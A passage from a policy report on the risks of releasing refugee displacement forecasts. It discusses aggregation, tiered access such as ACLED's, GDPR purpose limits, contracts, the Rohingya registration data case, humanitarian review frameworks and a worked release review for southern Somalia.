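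UNHCR's figures give a rough idea of how quickly information about movement ages. Most sudden increases in displacement lasted one to three months, so a three-month delay would outlast many of them. But data that old can still help predict large movements. UNHCR tested a very simple forecast that assumes each square will stay in the band where it was last observed. For large movements, it scored 0.53 one month ahead, 0.36 three months ahead and 0.22 six months ahead. Like the F1 score in the conflict tests, this score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when more alarms are correct and fewer events are missed. Random guessing would score only about 0.003 because large movements are so rare.

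By this measure, information about large movements therefore loses more than half its value in five months, but it is still far better than a guess. Movements also follow the seasons, with a peak in the late dry season and early planting period, and this peak has grown over time. A map of last year's displacement could help someone decide where to put a checkpoint this year. Delaying publication by a few months protects people on a single journey, but it is less protective of a community that has to flee repeatedly by the same route.

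### How coarse figures can be combined

Aggregation can also fail because someone puts the detail back. UNHCR had to do this to build its own model, since only about a third of its registration records gave a refugee's home village. Wells, Henningsen and Kengne (2025), in *Gridding Forced Displacement using Semi-Supervised Learning*, describe how they estimated the square that the others came from:

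1. They took the district of origin from each record and found which squares it overlapped.
2. They used Google's public map of buildings to calculate the share of the district's buildings in each square. In Arsi, a zone in Ethiopia, one square held about 41 percent.
3. They placed refugees whose village was known, using public map data on towns and villages.
4. An algorithm assigned each remaining refugee to a square, based on the buildings and on refugees with similar records whose village was known.

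They report that this put 92.9 percent of the records in the right square. That figure includes easy cases, such as districts that lie entirely within one square. For records that needed the algorithm, accuracy was 84.5 percent. An outsider with only district totals would do worse, because the algorithm learned from refugees' individual records. In Arsi, someone who always chose the square with the most buildings would be right about 41 percent of the time if refugees came equally from all parts of the zone.

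UNHCR did something similar with hunger data. FEWS NET, the US-funded famine warning network, classifies large zones every three or four months. UNHCR used climate, conflict and other data to turn these classifications into monthly estimates for squares about 11 kilometres on a side. UNHCR reports 94 percent accuracy, but FEWS NET has no separate figures for the squares. The test therefore presumably shows how well the model reproduces the zones' classifications, not whether the added detail within each zone is correct.

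Several coarse releases from the same agency can reveal more than any one of them. Suppose the agency publishes a new three-month total for the valley each month. It forecasts 4,500 departures for April to June, then 7,000 for May to July. If its forecasts for May and June have not changed, its July forecast must be 2,500 higher than its April forecast. Anyone who knows that 500 people left in April can work out that the agency expects 3,000 to leave in July. Publishing totals only for fixed quarters that do not overlap would prevent this.

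Releases from different organisations are harder to control. An agency might publish only that 9,000 people will leave a province with 12 districts over the next 13 weeks, which leaves 156 combinations of district and week. If a hunger map shows conditions worsening in only three of the districts, and a weather forecast suggests that the roads will be passable in only four of the weeks, 12 combinations remain. A report that one bridge has reopened might reduce the number further.

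A skilled analyst could always have done this, but a militia can now ask an AI system to find the releases, match their dates and boundaries, and list the places that fit them all. The system may list the wrong places, for instance if the hunger map omits the district people are leaving. The forecasting tests described earlier did not measure how well AI systems do this.

Differential privacy limits what repeated releases reveal, but only about individuals. The *ε* values of the releases add up, so a publisher sets a maximum total and stops answering when it is reached. Without a limit, the militia could ask for the same count 100 times and average the answers. If each answer had fresh noise with *ε* = 1, the standard deviation would fall from 1.4 people for one answer to 0.14 for the average. The total *ε* would be 100, which guarantees almost no privacy.

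No agency can set a similar limit on what others publish about a valley. Agencies working in the same area could agree to use the same boundaries and reporting periods, so that nobody can work out the figure for a smaller area by subtracting one agency's total from another's. They could also check a new forecast against existing hunger maps, road reports and building data before releasing it. If those sources already identify the valley, there is little reason to publish only the provincial total.

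## Restricting who sees a forecast and what it may be used for

Publishing a less detailed forecast keeps the details from aid workers as well as from the militia. An agency that expects the 3,000 people to leave the valley next week may want to tell only the charities bringing water when the people will leave and by which road. It then has to decide whom it can trust with the forecast. It also needs some influence over what recipients do with it, since a charity can forward an email and a refugee ministry can pass a map to the border police.

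### Four ways to share a forecast

| Method | Who learns what | How the militia could still find out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Everyone sees the valley, road and week | By reading the forecast | No protection |
| Tiered access | The public sees a provincial total; approved users see the valley and week | By posing as an approved user | Residents and small charities may not qualify |
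| Named recipients | Five aid agencies see the full forecast under contract | Through a leak | Other groups that could help don't know |
| Forecast kept in-house | Partners hear only "send water to the valley on Monday" | By watching the trucks | Outsiders can't check the forecast |

Naming recipients works best when there are few of them. If each of *n* recipients has a chance *r* of leaking the forecast, and their leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is

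*1 − (1 − r)ⁿ*

If *r* is 2 percent, the chance is 18 percent with ten recipients and more than 99 percent with 300. UNHCR's weekly reports on refugees' social media went to several hundred recipients. A single recipient can also be a very large organisation. Under the World Bank's contract with the conflict data project ACLED, any employee who registers can extract the data, according to the Bank's *Conflict Location and Trends Monitor*.

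An agency that shares only a decision reveals much less. *Model Report* (2022), from the UN's humanitarian coordination office (OCHA), describes a drought trigger for Burkina Faso that gives a go or no-go based on how likely poor rains are and how much of the country they would affect. The rainfall forecast behind it is public, so anyone who knows the rule can work out the answer, but this does little harm with drought aid. For the valley, the agency would have to keep both its model and its threshold private, and an alert would still reveal that the forecast had crossed the threshold.

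### How ACLED sorts its users

ACLED records battles, attacks on civilians and protests around the world, and forecasting tools such as the Danish Refugee Council's Foresight model use its data. In 2025, ACLED introduced four levels of access. Open users get totals for each region or county. Research users also get individual events, after a 12-month delay. Partner users get individual events every week, and Enterprise users get them faster, along with private briefings and an account manager.

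All four levels include ACLED's own forecasts. ACLED's *CAST methodology* describes a system that predicts the number of violent events in each province for the next six four-week periods. A member of the public can therefore see a forecast for the next 24 weeks but not a list of last month's battles. A provincial total is a poor guide to where to set an ambush because it lacks the places and dates that a list of recent events gives.

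ACLED sets a user's access level according to its relationship with their organisation, which it identifies from their email address. Anyone who registers with Gmail gets Open access. ACLED doesn't consider how much power users have over the people in the data, so a defence ministry with a licence could see much more than a volunteer in the province concerned. ACLED also seeks such customers. A 2026 webinar listed in GovEvents' *Tracking 2026 Global Conflict* promoted ACLED's early warning tools to "defense, intelligence and security communities".

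ACLED explains the change mainly as a way to match data to users' needs and to stop organisations from reselling its work or building substitutes for it. Those are reasonable aims for a non-profit that has to pay for its research, but they are different from protecting civilians. The levels probably give civilians some protection, since a small armed group without a licence can't get detailed data on recent events, though an army that fought in those events already knows about them.

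### What EU data protection law covers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) includes a purpose limitation. An organisation that collects personal data must state a specific purpose and may not later use the data in an incompatible way. To judge whether a new use is compatible, it has to consider:

- how closely the new purpose is linked to the old one
- the context, including people's relationship with the organisation
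- how sensitive the data are
- what the new use could do to the people concerned
- safeguards such as encryption

Suppose a Danish charity registers families for food parcels. Using the same records to decide where to build a food store would probably pass the test, because the purposes are close and the families are likely to benefit. Giving the records to border police would almost certainly fail. But the charity can skip the test if the families consent to the new use, or if an EU or national law allows it, for example to protect public security. A state can therefore override the purpose limit by passing a law, as long as the law is necessary and proportionate.

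The GDPR also treats statistics and scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if the organisation takes precautions, such as using no more personal data than it needs. An explanatory note in the GDPR adds that statistical results must be aggregate and must not support decisions about "any particular natural person". Together, these rules let a forecast leave the law's protection in four steps:

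1. The charity registers families for food, and the GDPR covers their records.
2. It trains a displacement model on the records. The GDPR still applies, but the exception for statistics makes the new purpose compatible.
3. The model forecasts that 3,000 people will leave the valley. This identifies nobody, so the GDPR doesn't cover it.
4. A border force gets the forecast and closes the road. It has used no personal data, so it has broken no purpose limit.

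A regulator has the best chance to intervene at the second step. It can demand an impact assessment or object that the processing is unfair, as the EU's data protection supervisor did with the asylum agency's social media monitoring. If a group is so small that a reader could identify its members, the forecast itself may count as personal data. But a model built only from rainfall, prices and conflict totals may never use personal data. The duties for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act don't cover such forecasts either.

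EU bodies such as Frontex follow a separate regulation with very similar rules. UN agencies generally regard themselves as exempt from both because of their legal immunity, and rely on their own policies.

### What a contract could add

A contract can restrict a forecast that contains no personal data, because a contract covers whatever the two sides agree on. ACLED's terms already restrict conflict data in this way. The table draws on ACLED's *End User License Agreement (EULA)* (2025) and *Content Usage Terms* (2025), and lists who could enforce each clause if the user were a government.

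| Clause | ACLED's standard terms | Who could enforce it against a state |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | No use that may "harm, target, oppress" a person or group | ACLED can cut off access; a court can act only if the state is not immune |
| Onward sharing | Users may publish only work from which nobody can rebuild the data | ACLED, if it discovers the leak; the state's own laws may require a ministry to share with the army |
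| Audit | Users keep records, which ACLED may normally inspect once a year | An auditor, but only if the state lets the auditor in |
| Expiry | No fixed end date | The publisher, by closing the account |
| Withdrawal | After termination, users stop using the data, delete them and have a senior executive certify that they have stopped | The publisher can stop sending data but can't confirm deletion |

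Governments need a separate public-sector licence, so their terms may differ from these. ACLED also commits to monitoring harmful use, but accepts no liability if it fails to.

Courts in most countries will not hear a case against a foreign government unless an exception applies, for instance because the government was making a commercial deal or agreed in advance that the other side could sue it. ACLED's standard terms send disputes to courts in Madison, Wisconsin, and don't mention immunity. No court could act before the 3,000 people reached the road, and a publisher that later won might not be able to collect damages, because a state's property usually has further protection.

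A state's own courts are sometimes more useful, because foreign immunity does not apply there. The people in the valley have not signed the contract, but the agency could include a term that lets them enforce it. They would still have to learn that the forecast existed and find a lawyer.

The publisher can therefore enforce its terms mainly by threatening to withhold the next forecast. A border force that wants next month's figures has a reason to keep to the terms this month. This works only if the publisher can withstand the consequences of cutting off a user. A charity that cuts off a ministry may lose its permission to work in the country, and a company may face penalties like those the Pentagon imposed on Anthropic.

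A contract for the valley forecast should be stricter than ACLED's. It could list the permitted uses (water, food, shelter and medical care) and ban using the forecast to stop people or turn them back. Access could end automatically at the end of the week. To trace leaks, the agency could give each recipient a slightly different number, such as 2,990 for one and 3,010 for another. Even with all these measures, an officer who had read about the road would still know about it after his access ended.

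### The Rohingya registration data that reached Myanmar

A case from Bangladesh, involving personal data rather than a forecast, shows that a promise about how information will be used can fail even with a written agreement. Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021) reports that in June 2018 UNHCR and Bangladesh's government began registering hundreds of thousands of Rohingya refugees who had fled persecution and mass killing in Myanmar. Each refugee over 12 received a "Smart Card", which they needed to get food and other aid.

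UNHCR had signed a data-sharing agreement with Bangladesh that January. Bangladesh had also agreed with Myanmar to check which refugees could return. Between 2018 and 2021, Bangladesh sent Myanmar at least 830,000 names, with thumbprints, photographs and other details. Myanmar reportedly agreed to let about 42,000 people return. UNHCR told Human Rights Watch that it had not drawn up these lists, but that from 2019 they included data from the joint registration.

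Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees. Only one said staff had asked whether Myanmar could see his data, and he felt unable to refuse because he needed the card. Another found "yes" already marked on his receipt, which was in English, a language only three of the 24 could read. Twenty-one later learned they were on the list of people Myanmar had cleared for return, and went into hiding in other camps. Bangladesh had not forced any Rohingya in the camps to return when Human Rights Watch published its findings.

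UNHCR denied any wrongdoing. It said staff had asked every refugee two separate questions, one about sharing data for aid in Bangladesh and one about sharing it with Myanmar, and that people who said no to the second could still get a card. It also argued that most Rohingya had no papers proving where they came from, so a record of their origin would protect their right to go home. According to Radio Free Asia's *Rights Group*, UNHCR said it had clear policies to keep refugees' data safe.

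The interviews can't show how many refugees gave informed consent, because the 24 people interviewed were not a typical sample. Nearly all were on Myanmar's cleared list, compared with about 5 percent of the people whose names Bangladesh submitted. But some of the evidence against UNHCR comes from its own staff. One staff member said on a Rohingya radio show in September 2018 that there was no association between the card and repatriation, but also mentioned that Bangladesh would give Myanmar some limited information. That November, an official told Reuters that the exercise was "not linked to repatriation", a quote UNHCR later complained was selective. Staff also acknowledged that they had not carried out a "full-fledged" data protection impact assessment. Human Rights Watch's account of whether refugees understood what they were agreeing to is more convincing than UNHCR's.

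If UNHCR is right, nobody broke the purpose limit, because checking eligibility for return was one of the purposes from the start. A purpose limit protects people only if the purpose is narrow and they have a real chance to refuse it. Under its own guidelines, UNHCR should not share information on individual cases with the authorities of the country a refugee has fled. In this case, the data went to the host government, which passed them on to those authorities.

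People described in a forecast are in a weaker position than the Rohingya were. Nobody asks the residents of a valley whether an agency may forecast their departure, or gives them a receipt that could show who will see the forecast.

### The humanitarian sector's own rules

Aid organisations have written rules that cover some of what the law leaves out. The most relevant to forecasts is the peer review framework of OCHA's Centre for Humanitarian Data. The Centre's *Reviewing the Danish Refugee Council's Foresight Model* describes the five steps of a full review: the developers describe their model on a standard form, experts check its methods, the developers submit a plan for using it, an ethics reviewer examines the risks, and the Centre writes a final report.

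In the ethics step, the reviewer considers how the model could fail and how each failure would affect each group involved. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *A Peer Review Framework for Predictive Analytics in Humanitarian Response* (2019), an early draft, lists inaccuracy, false alarms, missed crises, lack of transparency, gaming and bias. The list omits coercive use of an accurate forecast by an authority, though reviewers can add their own problems. Reviewers do check whether a reader could identify vulnerable groups from the results, and whether the forecast is consistent with the policy of the country's government. The second check is sensible when a ministry runs the relief effort, but a famine warning about Sudan would have failed it. According to Poirier's *A framework for the responsible use of predictive analytics*, the Centre has since expanded its list to 17 possible problems.

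When the Centre reviewed Foresight in 2020, it stopped after the technical check. It considered the model exploratory and thought it could not judge the ethical risks until someone had decided what the forecasts would be used for. It planned to finish the review once the model was ready for use. Waiting made sense for assessing the risk of mistakes in aid planning, but a reviewer who looks only at the planned use will miss the risk that the forecasts are used for something else.

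The Danish Refugee Council had considered the risk independently. In the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Model Card* (2020), the developers write that the Foresight model leaves out which parts of a country people are likely to flee and where they will go, for reasons of ethics, accuracy and access to data. They admit that this makes the model less useful for operations.

The review is voluntary. Developers request it, and under the 2019 draft they decide whether to publish the results. They also don't have to make the changes that reviewers recommend, according to *ABOUT ML in Practice* (2023) by the non-profit Partnership on AI. Partnership on AI held workshops with the Centre's staff and found that the volunteer reviewers often couldn't tell whether anyone had acted on their advice. Developers also had reasons to leave unflattering facts off the form. The study examined how the process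 worked but did not test whether reviewed models caused less harm. ACLED's forecasting system also went through the process, and the Centre for Humanitarian Data published a report on it in September 2024.

The Inter-Agency Standing Committee (IASC), which coordinates the UN's aid agencies and other large humanitarian organisations, has broader guidance. Its *Operational Guidance* (2023) recommends that organisations assess the impact of handling data, sign agreements before sharing data, and agree on a common protocol in each crisis that sets out which data are sensitive. Sensitive data under the guidance include any that are likely to harm "identifiable persons or groups" if the wrong people see them, even if the data are not personal. The valley forecast would clearly qualify, so on paper the guidance fills the gap in the GDPR.

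The IASC guidance is voluntary. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Data Policy* reports that humanitarians in 21 countries have adopted at least one of the recommended actions, most often the common protocol. But adopting a protocol does not necessarily change what anyone shares. IASC itself describes practice as often inconsistent and lists a lack of accountability among the sector's problems.

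The *Handbook on Data Protection in Humanitarian Action*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross, is more detailed but narrower. It advises organisations to specify their purposes, check that any new use is compatible, and assess the impact of processing that could put people at risk. These rules resemble the GDPR's and mainly protect personal data. They would have been relevant to the Rohingya registration, but are less useful for a forecast that names nobody. The handbook is voluntary, although organisations may have to follow similar rules under national law or their own policies. Nobody seems to have publicly evaluated whether it has changed what agencies release.

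At a 2020 meeting on displacement forecasting, one participant also observed that discussions of ethics often focus on data protection law instead of on avoiding harm, according to IOM's *Workshop on Forecasting Human Mobility in Contexts of Crises*. Participants agreed that more detailed data are usually more useful and more open to misuse, but did not settle how to balance usefulness against the risk of misuse.

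The newer *SAFE AI Framework* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) pays more attention to what happens after release. It recommends formal points at which an organisation must decide whether to continue with an AI system, and contracts that secure the right to audit the system and to leave. It lists repurposing as a risk and covers people affected by the system who never use it. This framework is also voluntary, and it is too new for anyone to have measured its results.

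### Objections to restricting access

Restrictions on access can favour powerful states. If recipients must sign a licence or use an official email address, a foreign ministry can qualify more easily than a village committee, which may not have its own email domain. *Seeing is Predicting* (2022) warns that anticipatory action based on data can deepen inequalities between rich and poor countries, and between marginalised groups and the officials who make decisions about them. An agency can reduce this problem by choosing recipients according to their need for the forecast and the harm they could do with it. A local alert committee that finds housing for displaced families would then qualify before a defence ministry, even if the ministry funds the model.

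Residents are harder to include, because anything an agency tells a whole valley will soon reach the militia. The agency could still ask people residents trust to warn them that the road may become dangerous and tell them where to find help, without saying how many people it expects to leave or when. McElhinney and colleagues want more disclosure than this, since their framework is organised around communities' right to know. But residents already know their own plans, and may care more about where the militia is than about a forecast of their own behaviour.

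Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. In *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026), Razakason and three colleagues used weekly releases to measure delays in ACLED's reports, and found that its most recent figures tend to be too low. Researchers who could see only year-old events couldn't have done this, because most of the late reports would have been added by then. Displacement models that use recent ACLED data could be wrong for the same reason. An agency that restricts a forecast can publish its method and overall accuracy, give a few independent researchers full access, and release old forecasts once they are no longer dangerous. Outsiders would still find some errors too late to help people who were fleeing.

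Aid workers also worry about delay. The Centre's 2019 draft estimated that a peer review would take one to two months, but the people in the valley will leave next week. The agency therefore has to review the model and choose recipients before a crisis, as anticipatory action schemes do when they agree on thresholds and budgets in advance. After that, it can send each forecast within minutes and repeat the review only after an important change, such as a new government or a finer version of the model.

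### A release review for southern Somalia

UNHCR's grid model, CLIFDEW-GRID, would be a good subject for a release review, since staff at Kenya's Dadaab refugee camps have discussed using it. Suppose next month's map puts three neighbouring squares in southern Somalia in the highest band, more than 500 people each. For each possible recipient, UNHCR would ask what power it has, how it has used that power, what it would learn from the map and how little detail it needs.

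| Possible recipient | Power and record | What the map would add | Least detail needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid agencies in the three squares | Can't stop anyone, but could leak the map | Where to put supplies before people leave | Square and month |
| Aid workers at Dadaab | Run camp services; no control of the border | Time to prepare shelter | Range of likely arrivals at the camps |
| Kenya's government | Controls the border; hosts many Somali refugees; tried to close Dadaab in 2016 | Advance notice of where people may set out from | Range of likely arrivals, by quarter |
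| Al-Shabaab, if UNHCR publishes the map | Controls many roads; stopped people from fleeing during the 2011 famine | Notice of departures from areas it doesn't control | None |

The main reason not to publish the map is that Al-Shabaab, the armed group that holds much of rural southern Somalia, could learn from it. The group would probably learn little about villages it already controls, where it can see people packing, but it could learn more about places just outside its territory. Aid agencies in the three squares need the detail, so UNHCR could share it with a handful of named agencies under a contract that bans onward sharing and expires at the end of the month.

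Kenya is a harder case. Its government has housed Somali refugees for more than three decades and needs time to find land and water for new ones. But it also ordered the Dadaab camps closed in 2016, and stopped only because Kenya's High Court blocked the order the following year. UNHCR could give officials a range for the number of arrivals, which is enough to plan a camp and doesn't reveal which grid squares people will come from. It would have to estimate this range itself, since the model doesn't forecast where people go. Kenyan officials help run Dadaab, so UNHCR should assume that whatever it tells aid workers there will reach the government.

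Everyone who receives a forecast also needs to know that the model misses almost half of large movements. Otherwise, a border official or camp manager might take a map that shows no large movements as proof that nobody is coming.

UNHCR should decide in advance what would make it change course:

- If Kenyan forces start turning Somalis back at the border, it suspends the forecasts for the government and tells camp staff about arrivals only in broad terms.
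- If the detailed map turns up outside the named agencies, it stops sharing the map until it finds the leak.
- If the agencies can't point to any decision they changed because of the map after six months, it ends their access, since the map then carries a risk and brings no benefit.
- If the same detail becomes public elsewhere, it lifts the restrictions, which no longer protect anyone.

UNHCR would rarely be able to prove that a forecast caused a pushback, because Kenya might have tightened the border for another reason, such as an attack by al-Shabaab, so it shouldn't wait for proof. A suspension of a few weeks would leave Dadaab less time to prepare, but UNHCR can reverse it, whereas people sent back to a war may not get another chance to leave. Someone outside the team that built the model should make the decision, because that team has an interest in seeing its forecasts used.
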